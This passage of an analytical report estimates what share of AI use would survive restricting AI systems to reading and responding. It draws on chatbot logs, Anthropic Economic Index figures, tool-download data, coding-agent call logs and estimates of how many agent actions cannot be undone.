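The first premise is well supported. The second is doubtful for any product that cannot act, for three reasons that need to be tested separately. The product's logs contain no actions, whatever users want. Users also learn not to ask for actions. Those who do ask get instructions, which a classifier labels as advice.

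The AI's side of a chat log is no evidence about demand for actions, because a product that cannot act will, almost by definition, have no actions in its log. The Bing data fit this. Purchasing was 118 times as common among users' goals as among AI activities, and executing financial transactions was 59 times as common. The few purchases on the AI's side are presumably labelling errors.

Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users from April to September 2024 and found that individuals hardly changed their habits. The overall mix of uses did shift, mainly because new users arrived with different habits. This counts against the idea that people gradually learn what a chatbot can't do and stop asking for it.

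Users do show some signs of learning, though. Over time, they tried 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject. The study's list of nine purposes has no category for asking the AI to act. The closest is website navigation, which includes people who type "gmail" because they want to do something with their email. Its share of conversations fell from 5.3% to 1.7% across all users, and it also declined among individuals who used Copilot on more than ten days. The analysis of individual change left out anyone active on fewer than four days, so it would miss people who asked for an action once, were refused and never came back.

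The premise is more plausible in another form. Most people probably assume from the start that a chatbot can't pay a bill, so they don't need to learn it. Habits that are fixed from the first conversation fit this version well, but they don't prove it.

Sometimes people who want an action get instructions instead, as in the computer example and, it must be, many of the purchases. But a mismatch between the goal and the AI's activity often has another cause. Of the ten goals that most outnumber the matching AI activity in the Bing data, software with the right permissions could complete three: buying goods, executing transactions and obtaining formal documents. Another three (athletic activities, preparing food and operating office equipment) mostly need a body. The other four are kinds of research, for which a response can be enough.

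Users sometimes want advice rather than action. Among the common activities with the highest share of thumbs-up ratings, four involved evaluating or purchasing goods and services. Many shoppers may have wanted help choosing and been happy to buy the item themselves. Thumbs ratings are weak evidence, however, because few people give them, and those who do are rating the reply they got without being able to compare it with having the order placed for them.

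Chatbot logs can understate how often people want an AI to act. Suppose people have 100 tasks they would gladly give to an AI, and 30 of them need an action. They bring the other 70 to a chatbot that can't act, along with 15 of the 30 in the hope of some help. The log then contains 85 conversations and no actions by the AI. Labeling the users' goals would show that 15 of the 85 conversations, or 18%, began with a task that needed an action. That is closer to the true 30% than zero is, but still well below it, because the log omits the 15 tasks people never brought to the chatbot.

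So the logs would show a high share of information-giving whether users wanted few actions or the product didn't offer them. Like the ChatGPT messages, the logs are a better guide to what users would have lost at the time than to what they would want from a system that could act. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that their data are old, and they describe software that lets models work as agents as an especially important advance since 2024.

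### Whether chat persisted once tools arrived

One reply is that people kept chatting with AI products after the products gained tools. If answers had only been a substitute for actions, chat should have declined sharply once the products could act.

Tools that take actions have not replaced the use of AI for information and writing. In M365 Copilot Chat, requests for information and requests to refine text still made up almost 60% of prompts in February 2026. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, had grown rapidly up to March 2026, as more firms adopted it and existing customers used it more. People used it for writing, technical work, communication and bringing information together. For use outside work, GeekWire reported on a Microsoft analysis of 37.5 million consumer Copilot conversations from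 January to September 2025, in which looking for health information was the most common use on phones at every hour.

In the M365 data, requests for information fell from 38% of chat prompts to 33% between June and September 2025, while requests to refine text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Counts and colleagues describe this as a move away from using chat as a search engine. A read-and-respond restriction permits both answering questions and producing text.

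The reply shows that demand for answers and outputs is large and doesn't depend on the lack of anything better. It doesn't show that demand for actions is small, because chat can grow while the work that needs actions grows faster in other products. Programming may be an example in both Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT. Counts and colleagues saw programming's share of prompts fall over the same summer and suspect that users moved to GitHub Copilot and similar tools, though they haven't confirmed this.

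## Delegation and finished outputs in Claude conversations

By 2026 Claude could take actions as well as answer questions, so data on its use avoid one weakness of the older ChatGPT and Copilot logs. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can edit files on a user's computer, and Claude Code, its programming agent, can change a codebase and run commands. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports, includes figures on how people use these products.

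The index's best-known figures divide use into automation and augmentation. These categories describe how much the user takes part, so the automation share is not the share of use in which the AI acts.

### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's classifier sorts conversations into five patterns, though a few fit none of them. Automation covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which the user hands over a task and comes back with corrections. Augmentation covers learning, task iteration (working together over several turns) and validation (asking Claude to check the user's own work).

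In February 2026, 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, were augmentation and 44% were automation, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). Automation was much more common on the API. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that it accounted for 77% of API use in August 2025, compared with 12% for augmentation. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) put automation at about three-quarters of API traffic in November 2025.

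API use since then is harder to interpret. In a March report, Anthropic (2026) describes a sharp fall in API automation by February, but only a slight rise in augmentation. If both are right, the share of records that fit none of the five patterns must have grown to make up much of the difference. A likely cause is Claude Code, which had come to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic and splits one job into many small calls that the classifier labels separately. PPC Land also attributes the fall to a change in how the workflows are classified.

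Small changes in Claude.ai's automation share may also reflect a change in the labelling model rather than in how people use Claude. The share fell from 49% in August 2025 to 45% in November, but Anthropic had switched the labelling model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between the two measurements. Model choice alone had made a difference of that size before. When Appel and colleagues labelled the August conversations with the older Sonnet 3.7, they got 45% automation instead of 49%.

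Even a perfect classifier would not settle how much AI use requires actions, because a user can delegate a task that changes nothing or work closely with Claude on one that changes a great deal.

| | Needs no action | Needs actions |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated (automation) | Translate a document into French | Issue 150 overdue refunds from a list |
| Collaborative (augmentation) | Improve a speech over several drafts | Debug the shop's live checkout system together |

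The translation is fully delegated, since the user types one instruction and gets the whole document back. This user would lose nothing under a read-and-respond restriction. In the debugging session, the shop manager describes the fault, Claude changes a setting and tries a test payment, the manager reports what the customer saw, and Claude tries something else. The classifier would probably label this task iteration because the manager takes part throughout, yet nearly every step Claude takes is an action.

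Anthropic's June 2026 report illustrates automation with two requests: translating a document, and editing an email and then making it more casual. Neither request requires Claude to take an action.

The same point in symbols: let *a* be the share of conversations that are automated, *x* the fraction of those that need an action, and *y* the fraction of all other conversations that do. Then:

share needing an action = *a* × *x* + (1 − *a*) × *y*

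The index measures the share of conversations that are automated, meaning the user delegates the task, but not how often delegated or collaborative tasks need an action. If 10% of each kind do, then 10% of all conversations need an action, whether the automation share is 44% or 77%. The automation share matters only to the extent that delegated tasks need actions more often than collaborative ones.

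On the API, results may well take effect before anyone decides on them, which would make them actions, like the shop's automatically sent drafts. Appel and colleagues describe businesses supplying the context, Claude executing the task, and the result going straight to end users or other software. But each API record in the index is a single prompt with its response, so it doesn't show what the company's software did next or whether an employee checked the text first.

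The names of API workflows can mislead for the same reason. In March Anthropic singled out two that had at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. The tasks listed under "Automated trading & market ops" are monitoring markets, proposing investments and informing traders, although the name suggests a system that places orders. Claude completes all of these tasks with an answer, and placing any order depends on software that isn't in the record. The other workflow, sales and outreach, includes researching potential customers and drafting cold emails.

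In its January report, Anthropic also gave the shares of API traffic for five kinds of office work. Writing personalised sales emails had the largest share, at 0.47%. Managing calendars and booking appointments had the smallest, at 0.16%, and is the only one of the five whose description clearly includes an action.

### How much Claude decides

Anthropic separately measures autonomy, meaning how much of the decision-making the user leaves to Claude. A classifier rates each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Anthropic reports an average of 3.4 on Claude.ai in November 2025. Anthropic checked this and other new classifiers against a human researcher's judgments on a small set of conversations, and considers them right in direction but not exact.

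Autonomy differs from automation because a user can delegate a task that involves few decisions, such as Anthropic's example of translating a paragraph into French. In November 2025, API traffic was much more automated than Claude.ai traffic, but Claude.ai users gave the model more autonomy on average.

Autonomy also differs from acting. Suppose the shop manager asks in a chat for a new website. Claude chooses the layout, the colours and most of the wording, so its autonomy is high, but customers see no change until the manager puts the site online. If the manager instead asks Claude to issue 150 refunds for amounts already set in a list, Claude's autonomy is low because it has almost nothing to decide, yet each refund moves money.

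The ratings in the June report fit this distinction. Autonomy was highest for outputs Claude can hand back, such as apps and websites, games and presentations. It was lowest for calculations, translations and short questions and answers. In the January data, requests about software development and about managing personal life both averaged about 3.5, although a software fix is much more likely to change a system.

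Some evidence suggests that deciding and acting go together across products. Anthropic compared 31 types of output and found more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of them. Across all conversations, autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. The rest came from a different mix of outputs.

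The choice of model explains only part of this. Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, 54% of the time, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork. But Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the cheaper Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Users have less reason to intervene when a tool can carry out a step and check the result, so restricting actions would probably reduce autonomy somewhat.

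Restricting a system to reading and responding would not reduce it to close to 1. A system that is only allowed to respond can still make most of the choices in a presentation or a business plan, and the user may approve the result without noticing many of them. The restriction would therefore do less to keep people from handing over their judgment than to prevent harms like deleted databases.

### What the conversations produce

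In its June report, Anthropic added a more useful measure, a classifier that uses more than 30 categories to label the primary output of each conversation. It also replaced the seven-day samples of earlier reports with continuous sampling. The headline results combine chat and Cowork and exclude Claude Code and the API.

The classifier found an output in 93% of these conversations. Explanations were the most common type, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. About a third of all conversations produced conversational outputs, such as explanations and guidance. Another third produced written deliverables, such as documents and presentations, and about a sixth produced code or technical work.

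Claude conversations seem to be aimed at finished work more often than ChatGPT messages, about half of which were labelled "asking". The comparison is loose because OpenAI labelled the request in a single message, while Anthropic labelled the main product of a whole conversation.

The mix depends on what the conversation was for. These are the leading types in each kind of use:

| Purpose | Leading outputs, as a share of conversations with that purpose |
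|---|---|
| Work | Documents and reports 20%, explanations 9%, email drafts 7%, analyses and summaries 6% |
| Coursework | Documents and reports 21%, explanations 20%, educational materials 11%, academic papers 6% |
| Personal | Explanations 25%, recommendations 22%, documents 6% |

Claude can return every type in this table as text. Together, these types make up 42% of work conversations, 58% of coursework and 53% of personal use. The total is lowest for work because work outputs are spread over more types. Some types outside the table, such as marketing copy, are just as easy to return in a reply, but others, such as apps, often need further steps before they are useful.

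The report's text names about twenty of the categories. Besides those above, they include translations, recipes, plans, calculations, creative writing, blog posts, database queries, scripts, games and images. None is a sent email, a booking or a payment, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that labels what Claude produced has no obvious category for a task meant only to change something elsewhere.

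### A surviving share based on outputs

The output figures still allow a rough estimate if each group of outputs is sorted by the loosest restriction that would block it. Any stricter restriction would block it too. From loosest to strictest, the three restrictions are a sealed workspace, search and reading without any computation, and text only.

The answer depends on assumptions about what users needed, so the table gives a favourable and an unfavourable case. The 10% for other outputs is the 93% minus the three large groups.

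| Group | Share | Weakest restriction that blocks it (favourable) | Weakest restriction that blocks it (unfavourable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational outputs | 33% | None | Text only |
| Written deliverables | 33% | None | Search and reading |
| Code and technical work | 17% | None | Sealed workspace |
| Other outputs | 10% | Text only | Sealed workspace |
| No output | 7% | Sealed workspace | Sealed workspace |

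In the favourable case, users can do what they want with an explanation, document or piece of code once they have it. The other outputs are images and similar files, which a literal text-only rule would exclude.

The unfavourable case assumes that every explanation relied on a web search or the user's files, and that every written deliverable had to be a formatted file, which Claude needs a workspace to build. It also assumes that all code and other outputs were useless unless Claude installed or published them. Both cases count conversations without an output as lost.

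Giving every conversation equal weight, and counting each as either kept or lost, produces these surviving shares:

| Restriction | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed workspace | 67% | 93% |
| Search and reading | 33% | 93% |
| Text only | 0% | 83% |

The low figures for the two stricter rules are not believable. Many people ask Claude to explain something that was in its training data, and an email draft doesn't need a formatted file. The figures do show that output labels are weak evidence of how much people depend on search and computation, so the labels are of little use for estimating the difference between a text-only rule and a looser one.

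The range for the sealed workspace is more informative, and the true share is probably in its upper half. Someone who asks for a short script or a database query can usually copy it out of the reply. Even when Claude would have had to install the code, receiving a working version provides part of the benefit. If code and other outputs keep half their value on average, the surviving share is 67% + 0.5 × 27%, or about 80%. The half is an assumption, and it seems too low for a ten-line script.

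The true figure could fall outside the range of 67% to 93%. The 7% of conversations without an output may include greetings and abandoned chats, which no restriction would affect. If all of them are like that, the high figure becomes 100%. The low figure could be too high if some of the written deliverables also needed actions.

### Actions behind an output label

Anthropic counts an output the same way whether it appears in the chat window or as a separate document. So a report Claude returns in a chat and one it saves into a company's records system are both "documents and reports", even though saving the second one is an action.

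For a single report the difference hardly matters, because the user can save it in a few seconds. But if the manager asks Claude to correct 400 customer records and write a report on the changes, the classifier could give this conversation the same label, because it picks one primary output. If Claude couldn't take actions, the manager would receive a list of 400 corrections to enter by hand.

Database queries raise the same problem. Anthropic classed 82% of the conversations that produced them as work, but the label doesn't distinguish between Claude writing a query for an analyst to run, running one to look up last month's orders and running one to delete those orders.

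When Claude writes a plan but takes no action, the label "plan" doesn't show whether the person also wanted the plan carried out. Travel itineraries are among the most common personal plans. Some people who receive one would gladly have let Claude book the trains and hotels too, while others enjoy choosing them.

Hidden actions are most likely in Cowork, since it can edit the user's own files. Combining Cowork with chat makes the estimate less certain, and how much less depends on Cowork's share of the total. If one in five conversations were in Cowork, and half of those were useless without changes to stored files, the restriction could remove up to 10 percentage points on top of the losses already counted. Both fractions are invented, but hidden actions in Cowork would clearly add to the losses.

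Claude Code is a bigger omission, and the estimate of 67% to 93% doesn't apply to it. Its growth also changes what the chat figures mean, because coding work is moving from chat to agents. OpenAI and Microsoft only suspected this shift, but Anthropic has data on both sides of it. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of tasks typical of computer and mathematical jobs fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API, where Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic.

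A move like this can make a restriction seem to affect less use even though people's needs haven't changed. Suppose that 20 out of 100 chat conversations need actions, so a restriction on actions would leave 80% unaffected. If 10 of those 20 move to Claude Code, the chat logs contain 90 conversations, of which 80, or 89%, would be unaffected. Across both products, the unaffected share is still 80%.

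## Which tool calls read, which change something, and which cannot be undone

Chat logs and output labels record what people asked for and what they got back. A model can change something outside its reply only by calling a tool or through software that acts on its text. Tool calls are therefore a closer measure of what a read-and-respond restriction would forbid, but many of them only read or calculate, so they still need sorting.

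### Turns that use a tool

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns and 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one outside tool in the week before 11 June 2026. A turn is roughly one user message plus everything the system does in response.

ChatGPT called a tool in 21.9% of turns, so it changed something through a tool in at most that share. The figure also includes turns in which it only searched the web or ran a calculation. Johnston and colleagues similarly call tool use an imperfect proxy for agency, since some tool calls occur in simple conversations.

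Web search is the clearest case of a tool call that isn't an action. Each query calls a separate program, the search engine, but changes only the reply. If the manager of the online shop asks what rivals charge for kettles, ChatGPT may make five tool calls without taking an action.

The ceiling also helps with the text-only restriction. The output labels on Claude conversations couldn't rule out that every explanation depended on a search. In ChatGPT, a text-only rule would have directly affected at most 21.9% of that week's turns, and many of those would have lost only some accuracy or freshness. (The indirect effect could be larger, because a turn without a tool call can draw on a search from earlier in the conversation.)

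OpenAI built Codex to carry out work, yet it used no outside tool in 39.7% of turns. Johnston and colleagues note that some Codex interactions are purely conversational, and other data on coding agents suggest why. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have them logged. In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the code that went into the project and used the agent for tasks such as understanding code or finding a bug. The most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for creating new code.

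The 39.7% of Codex turns that used no tool don't measure how much of Codex's value would survive a restriction. That figure could overstate the surviving value. For example, a developer might ask which of two fixes Codex recommends, get an answer without any tool call, and then tell Codex to apply that fix. Half of those turns used no tool, but the developer wanted the fix applied. The figure could also understate the surviving value, because the other 60.3% includes turns in which Codex only read files. The two figures don't show which error is larger.

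### Turns, requests and tokens

*State of AI* (2026) analyzes traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers access many companies' models. It uses a different unit, the share of tokens in requests that ended with the model calling a tool, and excludes requests that only offered the model a tool. Stein puts this share at about 15% by late 2025.

SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* reports much higher figures for one family of leading models on OpenRouter. About 55% of requests offered tools, and the model used them 83% of the time, so 46% of completions ended in a tool call. The difference between 15% and 46% doesn't show growth over time, because the 15% is a share of tokens across all models and the 46% is a share of completions for a single family.

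Counting by request also makes tool use look more common than counting by turn does. Suppose nine people each ask a model a question and get an answer without tools, while a tenth gives an agent a job that takes ten tool calls. The agent's software sends the model a new request after each tool result, so the job takes eleven requests, of which ten end in a tool call. Tool use then appears in one of the ten turns but in ten of the twenty requests.

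The difference is even larger when usage is counted in tokens, because each new request usually contains the whole history of the job. According to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*, more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter come from cached prompts, or text the model has already processed. None of these measures separates tool calls that read from those that act.

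### What agents' tools can do

Stein separates these kinds of tool calls by looking at the tools themselves. The study covers 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers package these tools in servers, small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools. A server for files might have one tool for reading and another for editing.

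Stein sorts tools into three classes. Perception tools, such as search engines and database lookups, access and read data. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and the agent's own memory, analyse or plan. Action tools directly modify an external environment, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each tool based on its name, description and inputs, with some context about its server. Fourteen human judges labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.7. This is much higher than the 0.36 for people sorting ChatGPT messages into O\*NET activities, probably because a tool's description usually states what it does.

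Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

Developers mostly install tools that can act, even though action tools make up only 36% of published tools and perception tools, which read, make up 51%. This is possible because developers install a few servers far more than the rest. On NPM, one of the two registries that supplied the download counts, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads.

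The 65% describes the tools on the servers people installed, not what agents did with them. Stein counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, even if no agent ever used it. For example, a browser server might have 14 tools that click, type or upload, and six that read pages. If a researcher installs it and has an agent only read a hundred pages, Stein would count 20 uses, 70% of them actions, although the agent took none.

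Download counts are also incomplete. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download counts. The counts leave out connectors that chatbot companies host themselves, which are how most people would give ChatGPT or Claude access to a calendar. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software and IT servers made up 90% of downloads, so the counts are very little help in estimating how often an agent in an accounts department pays an invoice.

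Stein's class of action tools is also wider than this report's definition of an action. It includes code interpreters in a sandbox, which the loosest restriction would allow, as well as logging in and passing work to another agent. The table compares the two classifications for some typical calls.

| Tool call | Stein's class | Changes something outside the reply? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
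| Search the web | Perception | No | Nothing to undo |
| Save a note to the agent's memory | Reasoning | Only later replies | Yes |
| Run code in a sealed workspace | Action | No | Nothing to undo |
| Click to the next page of results | Action | No | Nothing to undo |
| Edit a file in a shared codebase | Action | Yes | Usually |
| Book a restaurant table | Action | Yes | Usually, by cancelling |
| Email a customer | Action | Yes | No |

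The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers gave their agents more power to act, but weaker evidence that the agents' calls became more likely to change anything. It doesn't show what share of AI use a restriction would remove.

### What coding agents' calls do

Detailed logs of actual calls come mostly from programming. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a system that makes coding agents declare the purpose of each call. In 400 test runs with two models, 30% of 6,998 calls changed something, nearly always by editing a file. The agents also typed 3,714 commands into a shell, a text interface for running programs, mostly to look around the code and run tests. They declared 96% of these commands read-only.

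Shell commands are the main reason that counts of actions differ. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) groups every shell command with editing and writing. Applying that rule to the *EPISTEME* runs raises the share of calls that execute or write from 30% to 81%. The 30% figure is closer to this report's definition of an action, but it relies on the agents' own declarations, and a command declared as a test can still overwrite a file.

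The same uncertainty affects real use. Of the 2 million calls Baumann and colleagues logged, 16% used dedicated tools for editing or writing files and about 23% used tools that only read or searched. Another 46% were shell commands, including commands to Git, which tracks versions of code. Counting only these groups, between 16% and 62% of calls changed something, depending on how many of the shell commands did. The *EPISTEME* runs suggest a figure near the low end of that range, but developers at work ask agents to commit code and connect to other computers more often than a test does.

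Agents read so that they can edit correctly, then test the edit, so editing can be a large part of the job even when few calls edit anything. For one of the two models in *EPISTEME*, a check or a test immediately followed 73% of the calls that changed something. An agent blocked only from editing could still make most of its calls, but many of them would no longer be useful.

Where the edits take place matters more than how many there are. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 28.5 million tool calls from GitHub's cloud coding agents, almost all of them GitHub's own Copilot agent. Each session runs in a fresh, temporary workspace, where the agent reads and edits a copy of the project. The agent typically submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's developers can accept or reject. File operations made up 39.9% of calls and shell commands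 37.4%. Operations on GitHub itself, such as reading an issue or posting a comment, made up only 3.8%, or fewer than two of the 46 calls in an average session.

Most of these edits have no lasting effect unless somebody accepts the pull request. The proposed code counts as an output because a person decides whether to accept it before it takes effect, even though the agent made dozens of edits to produce it. The workspace isn't fully sealed, because the agent can reach GitHub, and opening the pull request changes a public record. But a provider could have the user open the pull request and leave the rest unchanged. An agent that edits the developer's own files directly makes the same kinds of calls, but each of those edits is an action.

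### Which calls someone can undo

Reversibility matters because some mistakes can't be repaired, even when a person notices them quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the estimate with the largest sample. Its researchers drew 998,481 tool calls at random from the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026, and had Claude judge each one from its context. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

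The 0.8% covers only irreversible calls, so it is lower than the share of calls that act. Booking a restaurant and editing a file are both reversible, because someone can cancel the booking or restore the old version, but a read-and-respond restriction would forbid both. The 0.8% is also a share of all calls, including those that only read. If 30% of the API calls changed something, as in the *EPISTEME* runs, irreversible calls would be about 2.7% of the calls that changed anything. This estimate is rough because it combines two quite different samples.

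A log often doesn't show whether a step can be undone. A company can restore a deleted database if it has a recent backup, but the call that deletes it looks the same with or without one. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions were real. An agent that orders a cryptocurrency trade may be using pretend money, and many calls that seemed to steal data were probably security tests.

Irreversible calls aren't always the most harmful. On a scale from 1 (a mistake would have no consequences) to 10 (a mistake could do substantial harm), a group of calls that sent automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7. Nobody can unsend a reminder, but a wrong one does little damage. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, although the agent was only reading. A rule against irreversible calls would block the reminders but still let the agent retrieve the medical records.

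Still, such a rule would be far milder than any of the three read-and-respond restrictions, because it would leave about 99% of calls unaffected. An agent could reorganise a codebase or fill a calendar, as long as someone could undo the changes. The rule would be difficult to apply in practice, because the system would have to recognise an irreversible step before taking it.

Anthropic also found that 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a need for approval. A restriction could still change a lot, because people may decide on fewer actions than these figures suggest. The 73% is an upper limit, since Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, such as when the agent was processing a message that a person had written. Being involved in some way is also much weaker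 than approving each call. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where approving each step is less practical.

Approving a step is also much less work than doing it. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, and a user can approve an edit to 40 files by pressing a key. If Claude Code could only read and respond, the user would have to make the edit themselves. Even the key press seems to be a burden, because new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were still watching, since they interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

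### From calls to tasks

Users care about whether a task gets done, and one task can contain many calls. Even if irreversible calls are rare, a large share of tasks might include one. Suppose each call in a task of *n* calls has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, whatever the other calls are. The chance that none of them is irreversible is 0.992 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

share of tasks with an irreversible call = 1 − 0.992^*n*

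For a task of 50 calls, this is 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33%. Fifty is a realistic length, since the GitHub sessions averaged 46 calls. Developers' sessions in SWE-chat had about 110 calls, with about nine per prompt.

Real calls aren't independent, however. A coding task may make 200 calls without sending anything to anyone, while an agent running a sales campaign sends an email with every other call. This clustering puts the irreversible calls into fewer tasks. The type of call also depends on when it is made. Baumann and colleagues found that agents tend to start by reading and searching, and that the last call in a turn is most often a Git or GitHub command, such as one that commits or publishes the work. In several test settings in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, reading and exploring fell from 60–80% of calls in the first quarter of a task to almost none in the last. If agents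 typically finish with a single irreversible step, the irreversible calls are spread over more tasks than chance would produce.

A formula that doesn't assume independence is:

share of tasks affected = 0.8% × average calls per task ÷ average irreversible calls per affected task

With 50 calls per task, the first two terms multiply to 40%. If each affected task has one irreversible call, 40% of tasks are affected, and if each has ten, 4% are affected. The share is lowest, at 0.8%, when all 50 calls in each affected task are irreversible.

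| Calls in each task | Lowest possible | If calls were independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.8% | 7% | 7% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 33% | 40% |
| 110 | 0.8% | 59% | 88% |

The 33% is close to the top of its range. Independence is a poor assumption mainly because it leaves out the sales campaign. Correcting for that could lower the figure a lot, or raise it only a little if single final steps are the norm.

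Tasks also differ in length, and a random sample of calls contains more from the long ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this over-represents work such as software engineering, where an agent edits files repeatedly. In an invented set of 100 tasks, an agent makes 50 coding calls in each of 71 tasks, all reversible. In each of the other 29 it makes five calls, and only the last, an email to a customer, is irreversible. Of the 3,695 calls, 29 (0.8%) are irreversible, but 29% of the tasks include one. If instead all 100 tasks took 50 calls and the only irreversible ones were 40 emails sent in a single task, 0.8% of calls would still be irreversible, but only 1% of tasks would be affected.

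The API figure fits both cases equally well, and Anthropic can't tell which one applies because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. AgentLogs keeps each call with its session, so researchers could use it to count affected tasks directly. But it covers only public coding projects, where irreversible steps are probably rarer than in sales or customer service.

### Correcting for labelling errors

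All of these calculations assume the 0.8% is accurate. With nearly a million calls, sampling error would move the figure by only about 0.02 percentage points. Mistakes by the model that labels the calls matter much more, because irreversible calls are so rare that mislabeling a small share of the reversible ones can produce as many false cases as true ones.

Two rates describe the mistakes. The detection rate is the fraction of irreversible calls that the model labels as irreversible. The false-positive rate is the fraction of reversible calls that it wrongly gives the same label. The measured share is the sum of the correct and the false labels:

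measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The model labelled roughly 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, as irreversible. Suppose it detects 80% of irreversible calls and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would be excellent for most purposes. About 5,000 of those labels would then be false, and the remaining 3,000 would be 80% of a true total near 3,800. The true share would be (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (80 − 0.5), or about 0.4%. If the model instead detects only half of the irreversible calls and has no false positives, the true share is 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6%.

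These error rates are invented, but both pairs are plausible, and they give results that differ by a factor of four. For tasks of 50 independent calls, the share with an irreversible call would be 17% in the first case and 55% in the second. If the false-positive rate were 0.8% or more, the measured 0.8% would be consistent with no irreversible calls at all. There must be some, given how many businesses use agents to send messages, but the measured figure is better evidence that irreversible calls are rare than of exactly how rare they are.

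The same correction makes the growth in action tools look larger. If the model that labelled Stein's tools correctly identifies 85% of action tools and mislabels 15% of other tools as action tools, roughly in line with its 81% agreement with human judges, the share of downloads would have risen from 17% to 71%, rather than the measured 27% to 65%. This is because errors in both directions pull a measured share towards the middle. The correction assumes that errors are spread evenly over downloads. Because 13 servers make up most of the NPM total, a wrong label on one popular tool could matter more than thousands on tools that hardly anyone installs.

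## How the result changes when users, messages, tokens or money are counted

Counting whole tasks instead of tool calls can raise the share of AI use that involves actions from under 1% to a third or more. The share can vary as much depending on whether one counts people, the text they receive or the money they pay. In June 2026, fewer than a fifth of users at companies that buy OpenAI's products had recently used Codex, OpenAI's agent, but Codex generated nearly two-thirds of the text.

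### People and tokens

Both figures come from Johnston and colleagues, who compared Codex with ChatGPT over the 28 days to 11 June 2026. They studied three groups: individuals on personal plans (Free, Go, Plus or Pro), organisational users on Business or Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff. An active user is anyone who used either product in that period. For each group, they calculated the share of active users who used Codex at least once and Codex's share of the two products' combined output tokens.

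| Population | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex | Codex tokens per Codex user, as a multiple of ChatGPT tokens per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% | at least about 20 |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | about 10 |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% | about 500 |

In organisations, counting tokens instead of users reverses the conclusion. Most people there use only the chatbot, but the agent produces most of the text. The Axios headline *AI agents are here for real this time* fits the token shares, while the reporter's remark that most AI users are still chatting with bots fits the user shares.

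The last column is a calculation from the other two. Let *u* be the share of active users who used Codex and *t* Codex's share of tokens, and assume that every active user also uses ChatGPT. Then:

multiple = *t* ÷ (*u* × (1 − *t*))

For organisations, the multiple is 0.633 ÷ (0.173 × 0.367), or about 10. For individuals, it is 0.165 ÷ (0.01 × 0.835), or about 20, and higher if the share of Codex users is well below 1%. The assumption that every Codex user also uses ChatGPT matters little. Even if no Codex user in an organisation used ChatGPT, the multiple would fall only from 10 to about 8.

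The 63.3% figure is not the share of organisational use that a read-and-respond restriction would remove, because many Codex turns use no tool and people bring coding agents plenty of work that needs no action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by their main aim. In about 56% of sessions, the aim was to write, fix or test code or to manage other agents, and in 17% it was to operate software, for example by deploying it. In another 14% it was to explore a system or plan a change, and in 13% it was to produce analysis or prose. A system that could only respond could do most of the work in these last two groups, which together make up 27% of sessions. With a sealed workspace, it could also write code for a developer to install.

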